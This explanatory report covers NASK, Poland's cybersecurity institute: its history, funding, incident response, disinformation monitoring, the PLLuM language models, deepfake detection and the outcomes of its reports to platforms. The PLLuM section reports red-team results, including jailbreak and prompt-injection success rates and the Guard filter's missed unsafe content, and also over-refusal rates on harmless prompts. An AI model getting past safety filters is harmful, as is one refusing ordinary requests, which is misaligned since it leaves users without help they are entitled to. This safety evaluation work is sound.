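# NASK, Poland's national research institute for cybersecurity: its work on AI, deepfakes and disinformation

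## What NASK is and how it came to work on AI and disinformation

NASK is a state research institute in Warsaw that works on cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and computer networks. Its name stands for Naukowa i Akademicka Sieć Komputerowa, or Research and Academic Computer Network. The institute keeps the registry of internet addresses ending in .pl, runs Poland's oldest computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, and takes reports of illegal online content through a hotline, Dyżurnet.pl. It also looks for disinformation on social media and reports it to the platforms, and it develops AI, including the Polish language models PLLuM and methods for detecting deepfakes.

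### From a university network to a state institute

NASK began in 1991 as a University of Warsaw team formed to coordinate university computer networks. NASK says on its *About us* page that it connected Poland to the internet that year. According to NASK's timeline, it took charge of .pl domain names in 1992 and left the university in 1993 to become an independent research centre. Its main job then was to give universities and research institutions internet access, but it also researched network technology and security.

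NASK began to specialise in security in 1996, when it founded CERT Polska, a team that takes in reports of attacks, works out what happened and helps the people affected. In its annual report for 2025, CERT Polska (2026) looked back on thirty years of this work. The number of software vulnerabilities the team handled rose by more than 300 percent in three years, according to NASK figures in Rzeczpospolita's *Etyczni hakerzy pomogą znaleźć luki w publicznych systemach* (2026). NASK has begun to offer outside hackers up to PLN 20,000 for each flaw they find in selected public systems.

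In 2005 NASK joined a European Union programme for children's safety online and opened the contact point that became Dyżurnet.pl. Dyżurnet.pl deals with the content of web pages, such as child abuse material, rather than with break-ins to servers. The 2005 entry is the first about content on NASK's timeline.

NASK's present legal status dates from June 2017, when the Polish cabinet issued the regulation *w sprawie nadania Naukowej i Akademickiej Sieci Komputerowej statusu państwowego instytutu badawczego* (Rada Ministrów, 2017). The regulation lists NASK's standing tasks, which include work on machine learning and AI, on biometrics (recognising people by features such as the face or voice), and on methods for analysing social networks. It does not use the word "disinformation", but it lets the supervising minister assign NASK other tasks. In the same year NASK became the operator of a network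 that gives Polish schools free internet access, and in 2018 it absorbed the Institute of Mathematical Machines.

### Who supervises it and who pays

The minister for digital affairs supervises NASK. The minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, appointed the current director, Radosław Nielek, to replace Wojciech Pawlak, according to *Zmiany w kierownictwie NASK* on the trade news site Brandsit. Nielek is a computer scientist who has written about 100 papers on subjects including AI and the credibility of information, according to NASK's *dr inż. Radosław Nielek*. He was still director in November 2026.

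NASK's two governing bodies are the director and the Scientific Council, according to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Wystąpienie pokontrolne* (2026), the ministry's report on an inspection of NASK's defence preparations. The council's independence has limits. When it amended NASK's *Statut Naukowej i Akademickiej Sieci Komputerowej* (2025), it had to send the changes to the minister for approval.

Under the 2017 regulation NASK may live on its own earnings, state subsidies, and EU and other foreign funds. The state's share is large. In April 2026 the ministry published a list of the subsidies it had awarded from its part of the budget in 2025, Minister Cyfryzacji's *Obwieszczenie w sprawie wykazu jednostek, którym w 2025 r. przyznano dotacje podmiotowe* (2026). The lines that name NASK alone add up to roughly PLN 470 million. Some of the entries give a sense of proportion:

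| Purpose of the 2025 subsidy | PLN million |
|---|---|
| Internet network for schools | 164.0 |
| Mobile communications for restricted information | 50.2 |
| Core subsidy to the institute | 38.7 |
| Expansion of a laboratory for AI applications | 31.0 |
| HIVE AI, language models for public administration (shared by seven institutions) | 18.5 |
| Monitoring of potential disinformation, with related research and education | 18.2 |
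| "Information shield" for the 2025 election campaign | 4.0 |
| Analysis and trials of synthetic content detection | 1.6 |

The ministry pays NASK about PLN 22 million for disinformation monitoring and the election shield, the work that causes most of the institute's political trouble. That is a little under five percent of NASK's total.

A firm figure for staff is harder to find. NASK's *Shaping a Digital Future* mentions three research divisions and 14 specialised departments but gives no headcount. NASK's gender equality plan, *Plan Równości Płci 2025–2026*, reports that 444 people answered an internal survey in early 2024, so NASK had at least that many staff then. The commercial database LeadIQ estimated about 1,000 employees in January 2026. That order of magnitude is plausible, but LeadIQ also spread the employees over four continents, which casts doubt on its data.

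### What the cybersecurity act asks of NASK

Poland's July 2018 act on the national cybersecurity system gave NASK a formal duty to the state. The act names three national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). In the consolidated text (Kancelaria Sejmu, 2026), the head of the Internal Security Agency runs CSIRT GOV, the defence minister runs CSIRT MON, and NASK runs CSIRT NASK.

The three CSIRTs divide incidents by who was attacked. CSIRT GOV covers government administration and the infrastructure most critical to the state, and CSIRT MON covers the defence ministry and the units under it. CSIRT NASK covers everyone else in the system, according to a summary by the data protection adviser Porady ODO. If criminals encrypt a town hall's files, CSIRT NASK handles the case, whereas CSIRT GOV would handle the same attack on a ministry. Ordinary internet users can also report incidents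 to CSIRT NASK.

Parliament amended the act in January 2026 to bring it into line with NIS 2, the EU's newer cybersecurity directive (Dziennik Ustaw, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o krajowym systemie cyberbezpieczeństwa oraz niektórych innych ustaw*, 2026). Under the version in force in July 2026 (Kancelaria Sejmu, 2026), incident reports go first to teams for single sectors of the economy, which must pass each one to the competent national team within eight hours. The authority for a sector may also hand its team's tasks to one of the three national teams. To give them to CSIRT NASK, the only one of the three hosted by a research institute, the authority signs an agreement with NASK's director, and the digital minister must consent. For the other two, it signs with the head of the Internal Security Agency or the defence minister.

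All these duties concern incidents in computer systems. A false rumour can spread on Facebook without anyone breaking into a computer, so NASK's role as an incident responder does not by itself explain why it works on disinformation.

### Disinformation, deepfakes and language models

NASK's *Protect yourself from disinformation*, a guide for the public, defines disinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading content designed and promoted to cause public harm or make a profit. False content that people pass on by mistake is misinformation, and true content used to do harm, for example by exposing private details, is malinformation.

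In December 2026, NASK published a summary of five episodes of disinformation from that year. In each, by its account, Russian operations exploited a security incident to manipulate information about Poland. Intent is often much harder to establish than in these cases. In July and August 2026, reports of pumas at large filled Polish media and social networks, and NASK filed the story under disinformation incidents. But someone who mistakes a large dog for a puma and posts about it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so by NASK's own definitions that post is misinformation.

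A deepfake is an image, sound or video made or altered with AI to pass for real. In its guide, NASK uses the word only for audio and video, and calls manipulation with simple, widely available tools a "cheapfake". But AI-altered still images can mislead in the same way. NASK reported that after tragic events in Kraków and Ostrowiec Świętokrzyski in November 2026, internet users ran photographs and video stills through AI tools to "edit" them, and so spread details that were not in the originals. Some of these users may only have been trying to make the pictures sharper.

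A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the words likely to come next. It can answer questions, summarise documents or draft letters by repeating that prediction. PLLuM is a family of such models adapted to the Polish language and to the needs of public offices.

### How a cybersecurity body took on disinformation

NASK came to work on disinformation gradually, not through a single law or decision. It had gained experience handling reports about content through Dyżurnet.pl since 2005, and the 2017 regulation added the analysis of social networks and a duty to do whatever the minister assigns. By March 2024 the institute had an Information Protection Division, which tracks disinformation and reports it to platforms. Magdalena Wilczyńska became its director on 11 March. In NASK's announcement (2024), she explained why such work belonged at the institute: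 "We have the funding, scientific expertise, and technological infrastructure."

On 21 April 2024, six weeks after Wilczyńska started, NASK published an account of false information during the two rounds of the local elections. In May 2025, before the presidential vote, it was working with other authorities under the name Parasol Wyborczy ("election umbrella"). By then the ministry was paying for disinformation monitoring and the election shield as separate tasks. In July 2026 NASK signed an agreement on information security with Polish partners and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office.

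The Disinformation Analysis Center presents this work to the public through analyses, teaching material and news of incidents. In November 2026 it published a study of the hashtag #Slavic, which it regards as a means of spreading Russian influence and which reached an estimated 120 million users. It also published a study of influence operations in video games, which more than 15.9 million Poles play. These figures measure audience size and don't show how many people changed their minds. The centre also runs contests in open-source investigation, in which competitors use public material to trace accounts and verify images. The first, in November 2025, was also the first of its kind in Poland's public administration.

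NASK's AI research developed alongside this work. The Department of Audiovisual Analysis and Biometric Systems studies both how to recognize people and how to detect fakes, because a system that identifies someone by face or voice is of little use if a forgery can fool it. The department mostly produces research papers, along with tools against synthetic content. According to NASK, two international conferences accepted eight of its papers at the start of 2026. The Natural Language Processing Department works on language models, and Anna Kołos heads its Linguistic Engineering Team, according to NASK. NASK also leads the HIVE AI consortium, which includes universities and institutes of the Polish Academy of Sciences and has developed PLLuM since 2025. In March 2026, the Department of AI Safety and Transparency, led by Sebastian Cygert, began a project on ways to evaluate large models and make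 them safer.

NASK's tie to the ministry has drawn political criticism. *Cenzorskie przepisy* (Warzecha, 2026), a column in the weekly *Do Rzeczy*, accused the government of using a scientific institution for ideological tasks at the bidding of a left-wing minister. The column is polemical, and neither the director's appointment nor the ministry's funding shows that any minister has told NASK which posts to report. The Disinformation Analysis Center's website also states that its materials express only their authors' views, not the ministry's position. Despite this disclaimer, the concern has some basis, because a minister from one political camp appoints the director and pays for the monitoring of election campaigns in which that camp is competing.

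### What NASK can do about a post

NASK has less power over false posts than the word "censorship" suggests. Anyone can send it suspicious content through an online form. Its analysts can assess the content and report it to the platform, which then decides whether to remove it, label it or take no action.

Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a national regulator can name an organisation a "trusted flagger". Platforms must then give its notices priority and decide on them without undue delay, according to *Trusted flaggers* by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The platform still decides what to do about each notice. The status covers only notices about illegal content, and much disinformation is legal. Applicants must show expertise, diligence, objectivity and independence from the platforms. The Irish regulator does not list independence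 from government, so NASK's tie to the ministry would not obviously disqualify it.

NASK does not appear to be a trusted flagger, and Poland has been slow to create a procedure for granting that status. In January 2026 a bill to implement the Digital Services Act was awaiting President Karol Nawrocki's signature, amid accusations that it would introduce state censorship, according to ngo.pl's *Co warto wiedzieć o DSA* (2026). By June another bill was before the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, and it included a procedure for naming trusted flaggers. The procedure was still in the text dated 21 July (Sejm, 2026). Without the status, NASK's reports are not entitled to priority under Article 22, though a platform may choose to take a state institute's report more seriously than an ordinary user's.

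The evidence on how well NASK does this work comes from tests of the language models and deepfake detectors, records of what its analysts found and reported around elections, and a survey of the public. It also comes from the legal texts that define NASK's place beside the AI Commission, Poland's market regulator for AI. NASK's own staff ran many of the tests and compiled the monitoring records, so on several points the institute is the main source on itself.

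## Tests of models: PLLuM and deepfake detection

PLLuM began as a university project in which NASK was one of six partners. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers at Wrocław University of Science and Technology tried it on 25 language tasks, several of them in Polish. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki et al., 2025), the consortium's paper on its models, reports that ChatGPT's Polish was often poor and that it knew too little about Polish history and culture. The Wrocław team decided to build a Polish model and formed a consortium with NASK, the National Information Processing Institute (OPI), the University of Łódź and two institutes of the Polish Academy of Sciences. The digital ministry granted the money in 2023.

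The partners planned to do the work over twelve months in 2024, according to NASK's *Polish Large Language Model (PLLuM)*. On 24 February 2025, the ministry presented 18 models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. This first phase cost PLN 14.5 million, and the ministry owns everything it produced, according to OPI PIB's *PLLuM*.

NASK then replaced Wrocław as leader of the consortium, which became HIVE AI. Two partners joined, according to NASK's *Polish language model PLLuM is available* (2025). The Center for Information Technology is to bring the models to civil servants and to mObywatel, the government app that holds Poles' digital ID cards. Cyfronet, an academic computer centre, supplies computing power. HIVE AI's *Supporting Public Administration* lists the new grant as PLN 18,983,055.

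NASK contributed mostly legal and safety work to the first PLLuM models. It commissioned the legal opinion on which texts the partners could use and wrote the entrance test for outside annotators, the people who write and grade answers for the model to learn from. Only annotators at NASK worked on toxic, controversial or adversarial prompts, because they had extra training for it. Wrocław coordinated the project, OPI built the tests on administrative questions, and a team at Łódź led the collection of example instructions. NASK is therefore responsible for much of how PLLuM handles dangerous requests, but the quality of the model's Polish is largely the work of others.

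### Finding text that the law allows

The consortium collected about 140 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw Polish text for the first stage of training. Polish copyright law lets research institutions use published works for research, but Kocoń and colleagues found no such exception for a model that anyone can download. For an open model, the consortium needed official documents, works out of copyright or licensed works, and it asked more than 50 publishers and other organisations for permission.

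This left much less text for the models meant for commercial use, which were trained on about 30 billion tokens, compared with about 150 billion for the non-commercial ones, according to Science in Poland's *NASK*, an interview with Szymon Łukasik, who directs NASK's AI safety research centre. The smaller figure is uncertain because Kocoń and colleagues also give 30 billion, but elsewhere in the same paper they put the openly licensed text at 8 billion tokens and count only 5 billion tokens of Polish cleared for open models.

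Even 30 billion tokens is very little, only 2.5 per parameter for a model with 12 billion parameters. Developers of leading models use a trillion tokens or more, which would be at least 83 per parameter for a model of that size. A model that starts from random numbers has to learn grammar, facts and reasoning from its training text, while an existing model has already learned most of this from other languages and mainly has to improve its Polish.

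The consortium also trained a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on its full collection, which it put at 180 billion tokens for this purpose, or about 26 per parameter. The model wrote grammatical Polish, but it made up facts and did badly on the benchmark tasks. However, it needed only 2.19 tokens for an average Polish word, while a comparable model from the French company Mistral needed 3.14. Text split into fewer tokens takes less computation to process.

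The consortium therefore built the released models by continuing to train existing ones, Meta's Llama and several of Mistral's, on mainly Polish text. Some also had a final round of training on about 500 million tokens of selected high-quality material, which greatly raised their scores.

### From raw text to a cautious assistant

A model at this stage can continue a text but is bad at following requests. Instruction tuning trains it to follow them, using examples that pair a request with a good answer. The consortium had 77,574 such examples. People wrote or adapted just under half, software converted most of the rest from existing Polish datasets, and other language models generated about 7 percent. The human-written examples matter because models trained mostly on English text use English conventions in Polish. Polish testers saw e-mails whose content was correct but whose opening and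 closing were literal translations of stock English phrases.

The next step is preference training. An annotator ranks four answers to the same prompt, which gives up to six pairs of a better and a worse answer. Training then makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. By October 2024 the consortium had 57,374 such pairs. It had also tried machine-translating English data, but only about 5 percent of the translated examples passed human checks, and the models trained on the Polish data alone performed best.

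The last layer is a filter called Guard, which checks both the user's question and the model's answer. If it finds a problem in a finished answer, it sends the answer back to the model for revision and checks the new version. If the answer is already appearing on the user's screen, Guard can only cut it off. An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 test prompts, and Guard classified 94 percent of them correctly. It missed about 8 percent of the unsafe material, and its detector for verbal aggression was weak: about a third of the detector's alarms were false, and it missed about a third of the aggressive texts.

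### How safe are the models?

The consortium attacked its own models with 18,656 harmful prompts and used 9,724 harmless ones to measure how often the models refused without reason. The method came from a paper by Krasnodębska, Chrabąszcz and Kusa, the first two of whom worked on PLLuM for NASK. The consortium used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to classify answers as safe or unsafe. The table compares PLLuM with the versions that Meta and Mistral themselves tuned to follow instructions.

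| Underlying model | Attacks that succeed: Meta's or Mistral's version | PLLuM after instruction tuning | PLLuM after preference training | Harmless prompts refused: Meta's or Mistral's version | PLLuM after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 78.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 21.9% | 77.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.9% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 8.7% |
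| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.3% | 70.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% |

With instruction tuning alone, more than 70 percent of the attacks on PLLuM succeeded, far more than on the models from Meta and Mistral. Preference training reduced that to about 1 percent. The consortium has published both versions, and an office that downloads the "instruct" version because it follows instructions well gets almost none of this protection.

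The trade-off is more needless refusals. If a town hall's assistant refused 5 percent of ordinary questions, people would soon stop using it. The rate in actual use would probably be lower, because the harmless prompts in the test covered the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones, while most people ask a town hall about routine matters such as driving licences.

Such tests are worth running in Polish because a model can be much less safe in Polish than in English. On a new set of harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3 percent of the English prompts and 24.3 percent of the Polish ones. But NASK staff supplied PLLuM's sensitive training examples and also helped devise the attack method, so PLLuM may have learned to resist the kinds of attack used in the test. Outsiders using other methods might succeed in more than 1 percent of attempts.

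NASK later reported a slightly higher figure for the 12-billion-parameter model of July 2025: two or three of every 100 prompt-injection attacks succeeded, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland's NASK launches larger, safer PLLuM AI model* (2025). In such an attack, someone gives the model instructions meant to override its rules. NASK called its result significantly better than those of other open models. The two tests differ, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the model got worse.

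### Questions for a public office

PLLuM's prototype assistant for citizens first searches official websites and then passes up to five relevant passages to the model, which has to cite them and answer from them rather than from memory. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. OPI's RAG test has 100 questions and fixed scoring rules. In one question, a woman has spent PLN 4,000 on her grandfather's funeral and her sister PLN 1,000, and she asks how much funeral allowance each will get. A correct answer has to contain 3,200 and 800 and cite the right document. In another, the user asks for a joke about a building official, and the model should refuse.

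The consortium ran a second test with 110 other questions, in which another language model graded the answers by comparing them with ones people had written.

| Model | Fixed rules, 100 questions | Graded by a model, 110 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 91.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | – |
| Llama-PLLuM 70B | 89.7 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.8 | 84.5 |
| Bielik 2.2 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.7 | 90.3 |

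On the first test, the large PLLuM model scored eight points higher than Llama 3.1, the model it was based on, and about the same as the best commercial models of early 2025. On the second, it scored lower than Llama 3.1. Kocoń and colleagues attribute this to Llama's tendency to copy a lot of the source text into its answers, which raises its score for completeness. That may be right, but they also found that some of their internal models had overfitted to the first test, so the eight-point lead probably overstates the gain. The small model's gain is more convincing because it is much larger. On the first test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.7 and the PLLuM version scored 85.8.

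In a smaller experiment, four models each wrote ten essays for the Polish school-leaving exam. Experts found 9 errors in GPT-4's essays, 20 in PLLuM's, 34 in Bielik's and 53 in Llama's. PLLuM made 16 references to Polish culture, while GPT-4 made none. Ten essays per model are too few for a ranking, but the results fit the general picture that PLLuM contains more knowledge about Poland than its size would suggest.

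### New versions and real use

HIVE AI released the second generation of PLLuM in December 2025. Its model card, HIVE AI's *PLLuM*, lists about 70,000 handwritten instructions and 60,000 preference pairs, and claims top scores on public administration tasks but gives no numbers. Other models, including China's DeepSeek V3, generated about 45,000 of the roughly 163,000 instructions, or 28 percent, up from 7 percent in the first generation. In the University of Lodz's *PLLuM Shows No Signs of Slowing Down* (2025), Piotr Pęzik, HIVE AI's operational manager, had warned against mass copying from strong models and described a controlled method in which people check the generated data. The higher share is compatible with that method but makes the checks more important.

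In January 2026 NASK held a meeting in Warsaw on new models and deployments. By April Pęzik's team had signed an agreement with IBM and was starting on a PLLuM variant based on the company's open model Granite 4.0, according to the University of Lodz's *The Next Step in the Development of the Polish Language Model PLLuM* (2026).

There is much less evidence of daily use than of development. The consortium tested an assistant in mObywatel with users and called the results promising, but published no figures in its paper. Staff at five regional government offices also gave the consortium examples for an assistant that answers foreigners' questions, and they chose people to try it. In April 2026, more than a year after the first release, the University of Łódź still described the mObywatel assistant as one of the project's aims.

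### Does Poland need its own model?

The best argument for PLLuM is that an office can run it on its own computers, so citizens' questions never go to a foreign company, and can keep the same version for as long as it likes. The legal work on the training text also gives users some assurance of a kind that most commercial developers don't offer. The project has trained people in Poland to build and test such models, a benefit that would remain even if PLLuM fell behind.

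Pęzik goes further, saying that Poland needs "control over the data and principles upon which it is built". PLLuM provides only part of this control, because its makers chose the Polish text, but Meta, Mistral and now IBM chose what the underlying models were first trained on. The Llama-based versions are also released under Meta's licence.

The other objection is that general models keep improving without any Polish subsidy. Llama 3.3, which Meta built without the consortium's Polish training, scored 87.8 on OPI's first test, six points more than Llama 3.1 and only two fewer than PLLuM. The newest rival models in these tests date from the first half of 2025. Commercial models have advanced a long way since then, so PLLuM's near-tie with GPT-4.1 doesn't show how it would compare with them at the end of 2026.

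Poland has a second family of models, Bielik, whose developers also adapt foreign models to Polish. In the consortium's comparison across seven criteria, the non-commercial 12B PLLuM averaged 0.82 and Bielik 0.74. Much of PLLuM's lead came from how it handled harmful requests. Bielik scored higher on factual accuracy, 0.88 to 0.76. OPI PIB argues that the two projects can help each other by sharing data, which seems sensible but isn't a reason to pay for two sets of models.

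This evidence best supports adapting small models to Polish for offices that can't send their data elsewhere. Small models gained the most from adaptation, and these offices can't use the strongest commercial models. The case for a large general assistant is weak unless HIVE AI can show that its model still beats the open models now available.

### Detecting deepfakes outside the laboratory

NASK's research on deepfakes faces a problem similar to PLLuM's, because a detector can do well on a benchmark and still fail on the material that people actually encounter. The Department of Audiovisual Analysis and Biometric Systems studies this problem. "Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud - The Fall of Benchmarks", by Joanna Gajewska, Alicja Martinek and Ewelina Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, examines how well detectors of synthetic speech work in real fraud cases. The paper is listed in CVF's *Synthetic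 & Adversarial ForEnsics* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop at the computer vision conference WACV.

Such a gap arises because a benchmark typically contains clean recordings from speech generators that the researchers know. A fraudster may use a newer generator, add music and upload the result to a platform that compresses it. A detector that has learned the small traces of particular generators may not find them in such a recording.

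The same researchers analysed manipulated political advertisements that use lip-sync, according to NASK's *A Strong Start to the Year for the Department of Audiovisual Analysis* (2026). In a lip-sync fake, the forger changes a politician's mouth in real footage to match a new soundtrack. Most of the picture is genuine, which makes the fake harder to spot. The department also collected 224 manipulated videos and their originals. Comparing each pair shows researchers exactly what the forger changed, so they don't have to guess whether a detector reacted to the fake mouth or to poor lighting. But 224 videos is a small sample for measuring accuracy. If a detector caught 80 percent of them, chance alone would leave an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way.

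Koźbiał's *Polish Research on Biometrics and Deepfakes at WACV 2026* (2026) reports that Martinek presented work at the same conference on how deepfakes of politicians affect biometric systems. NASK is also developing its own detection tools. Its *Showcasing DROZD at IJCB 2025 in Osaka* (2025) describes one project, DROZD, which it showed there in September 2025. Three months later, NASK's *News from the Department of Audiovisual Analysis and Biometric Systems* (2025) reported that the department's projects were already in use against disinformation and synthetic content. Their use doesn't show that they are accurate, and the best available check on accuracy comes from abroad.

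In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested detectors from universities, government and companies on 232 images and 173 videos, some real and some fake, that had circulated on social media. Most were about American politics. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent, and a perfect detector gets 100. The best university or government detector reached 74.78 percent on images and 73.67 percent on videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones but also had trouble, especially with video.

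The test didn't include NASK's detectors. A tool trained on Polish political fakes might do better on Polish material, but it would still face the same low resolution and repeated compression. The American results are a reason to doubt any high score that comes only from laboratory data.

### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

A detector that performed as well in the real world as in the laboratory could still be of little use for scanning a whole platform, because real videos vastly outnumber fakes. The figures in this table are invented to show the effect. In both rows, the detector catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real videos.

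| Illustrative case | Fakes | Real videos | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning 1,000,000 videos | 1,000 | 999,000 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Checking 1,000 videos that people reported | 200 | 800 | 190 | 40 | 83% |

In the first case, an analyst would have to look at about 54 flagged videos to find one fake. If a platform automatically removed every flagged video, it would take down nearly 50,000 genuine ones. For even half its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one genuine video in a thousand.

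The second case is closer to how NASK can work, since its analysts check each report from the public. The same detector is useful there because people have already made a first selection. But 95 and 5 percent are generous assumptions. A detector that good would have an AUC of at least 90 percent, and none of the university or government detectors that Lin and colleagues tested came near that on real political material. For now, a detector's alarm is a reason for an analyst to look for the original footage, but it is too weak on its own to justify calling a video fake.

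## Monitoring records and a survey: elections, fakes and public reactions

NASK's analysts find some suspicious posts themselves and receive others from the public and other institutions. They monitor social media seven days a week and follow more than 3,000 websites and profiles, according to *Parasol Wyborczy*, the government's report on how it protected the 2025 presidential election. They can use social network analysis, which maps the links between accounts, to find accounts that work together. NASK considers it an effective way to detect the people behind a campaign.

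### From a suspicious post to a platform's decision

NASK doesn't report a post just for being false, so an analyst first checks whether it breaks the platform's rules or the law. Many posts break neither. In the second quarter of 2025, analysts turned down 3,267 of the 7,222 items that outsiders had sent in, according to NASK's record of how platforms treated its reports, *Reakcja platform społecznościowych na zgłoszenia w 2025 roku* (Kaczmarczyk, Popadiak and colleagues, 2026).

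If the post breaks a rule, the analyst reports it through whatever channel the platform offers. Meta and TikTok have special tools for this, Google takes reports by e-mail, and X has a contact point and a form for official requests. On LinkedIn, Discord, Telegram and Bluesky, NASK has to report posts much as any user would. Platforms don't say how long a decision will take, so analysts have to keep checking each case. Some cases also go to the police or the Internal Security Agency (ABW).

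After a murder at the University of Warsaw in May 2025, posts blamed a Ukrainian, although the police identified the killer as a Pole the same day. NASK's analysts reported the posts to the platforms and attached statements from the police and prosecutors. Meta passed one post to its fact-checkers, but the platforms did nothing else. The analysts never learned the result, and the post was still up when they checked again.

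Kaczmarczyk and colleagues sort the outcomes into three groups. "Removed" means the post or account is permanently gone. "Moderated" covers warning labels, partial cuts and suspended accounts. "Rejected" includes every report that gets no answer within two weeks.

### The 2024 elections and the Election Umbrella

Poles elected local councils and mayors in April 2024 and members of the European Parliament in June. The local elections showed that local governments were poorly protected against cyberattacks, according to gov.pl, and the government used this experience to prepare for the presidential election of 18 May and 1 June 2025.

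The digital and interior ministries launched the Election Umbrella in February 2025. Other partners included NASK, ABW, military counterintelligence, the foreign ministry and the state IT centre that maintains mObywatel. Officials met social media companies in sessions they called a "War Room". A separate team at the foreign ministry held classified meetings about foreign operations, usually weekly.

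Part of NASK's job was ordinary cybersecurity. It scanned 591 domains connected with the election committees and found 3,256 weaknesses, 121 of them high-risk. It also set up a direct channel to each of the eight committees that wanted one. These channels proved useful in mid-May, when someone sent text messages that looked like campaign material from the Civic Platform party. One committee alerted NASK, Rafał Trzaskowski's committee confirmed that the messages were fake, and NASK gave phone companies a pattern for blocking them.

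Between 1 January and 2 June, the disinformation team handled about 27,500 reports of all kinds and judged 23,700 of them valid. About 16,000 of the valid reports concerned accounts that posed as independent users but acted together. More than 15,000 accounts belonged to a single operation, mainly on X, which spread false warnings of terrorist attacks in Poland on election day. The operation targeted English speakers, and NASK did not see its content spread to Polish-language social media, so the largest part of the total is a poor guide to what Polish voters saw.

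Only 3,836 of the valid reports concerned the election directly. The counts are best read as approximate because they are not fully consistent. Outsiders sent in 5,105 election reports over the whole campaign, but the figures for the two voting weekends alone add up to 5,093. That would leave 12 for the rest of the campaign, although NASK passed on more than 400 valid ones from that time.

Many of the election reports were about suspected illegal campaigning, not falsehood. Polish law bans campaigning on election day and during the 24 hours before it, and people reported posts such as photographs of marked ballots. Such cases made up 2,656 of the 3,812 election reports that NASK sent to platforms in the second quarter. Platforms rejected 86 percent of these reports, compared with about half of the other election reports.

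The government's counts don't show what share of cases involved AI, because they sort cases by origin and by the rule broken. AI-made material appears in four of the eight influence operations that gov.pl describes, including a network of more than 220 Facebook pages and a set of invented articles about candidates. These eight are selected examples, so they are a poor basis for estimating the share across all cases. NASK's *Deepfake, influencers and bots* (2025) had named the three things in its title as the biggest threats to the election. Of the three, bots drew by far the most reports.

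NASK had its clearest success against fake candidate profiles. By the end of April it had found 176 cases of impersonation, and platforms had blocked 169 of the accounts. By contrast, in the first quarter platforms acted on only 4 of the 108 false claims about the election that it reported.

During the first round, a post on X claimed that people could vote several times by copying the certificate that lets voters away from home use any polling station. X took no action. Some election officials were meanwhile using an unauthorised app, made by a private association, that was meant to catch repeat voters. In Kraków, officials relying on the app refused ballots to two people with valid certificates, and a similar case occurred in Warsaw. Nobody has shown that the post led to the refusals, but they are among the few cases in these records where suspicion of fraud demonstrably kept people from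 getting a ballot.

According to gov.pl, the calm vote and high turnout helped to confirm that the programme worked. This is weak evidence, since both could have happened without the programme.

### The dispute over Facebook advertisements

In May 2025, NASK warned that political advertisements on Facebook might be a foreign attempt to influence the election. Its analysts had examined 135 ads that promoted one candidate and attacked two others. Within seven days, the accounts behind them had spent more than any election committee. The analysts linked websites used in the campaign to people and companies from other countries. NASK informed the security services and reported the accounts to Meta. The ads stopped after the warning, probably because whoever paid for them switched them off or let them expire.

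On 9 May an influencer told NASK about a suspicious offer of paid work. A foundation was recruiting influencers to talk about socially sensitive subjects before the vote, though its representative denied that they would support a candidate. NASK found that some foreign people and companies had links to both the foundation's campaign and the ads.

Meta maintained that the campaign's administrators were in Poland. According to gov.pl, the company had checked their phone numbers, identity documents and device locations. NASK answered that a foreign operation could pass such checks, which is true but doesn't show that this one did. The two accounts are compatible, because people in Poland can run ads with foreign money. Settling the matter would require tracing the payments, which was not part of NASK's website analysis or Meta's identity checks.

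NASK's side of the case deserves criticism. The government's account names neither the candidates nor the companies, so readers can't check the links or judge who stood to gain from the warning. It also starts with "possible" foreign links and ends with "evident" ones, without explaining what made them evident. These gaps matter more because NASK is tied to the digital ministry.

Poland also had no national authority that could check whether platforms were meeting their duties under EU law. CEE Digital Democracy Watch's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, a report on the first half of 2025, describes this gap as a central concern before the vote. NASK passed the case to ABW, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Foreign funding remains only a reasonable suspicion unless they establish who paid.

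### What happened to 46,511 reports

In 2025 NASK sent platforms 46,511 reports, and they removed or moderated 80 percent of the reported content, though most of that result comes from X.

| Reports in 2025 | Number | Removed | Moderated | Rejected or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46,511 | 12% | 68% | 20% |
| Found by NASK's analysts | 37,016 | 8% | 85% | 7% |
| Sent in by the public and institutions | 9,495 | 26% | 3% | 72% |
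| X | 33,834 | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| Facebook | 8,515 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| TikTok | 1,768 | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| YouTube and Google Ads | 1,624 | 9% | under 1% | 91% |
| All platforms except X | 12,677 | 39% | 7% | 54% |

X suspended large numbers of accounts from bot networks, and Kaczmarczyk and colleagues count a suspended account as moderated. Without X, the share of reports that led to action falls from 80 to 46 percent. For reports that came from outside NASK, it was 28 percent. So if someone reports a false post through NASK's form, the post will probably stay up even if an analyst agrees with the report.

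Kaczmarczyk and colleagues suggest that X can recognise bots more easily than false claims, because spotting false claims often requires knowledge of the language and the context. X's moderation team had only one fluent Polish speaker. X's contact point advised NASK to deal with false posts by adding community notes, which are comments that users write under other people's posts. TikTok gave another reason for delay, saying that it sometimes leaves a reported post up for a while to watch how the accounts behave.

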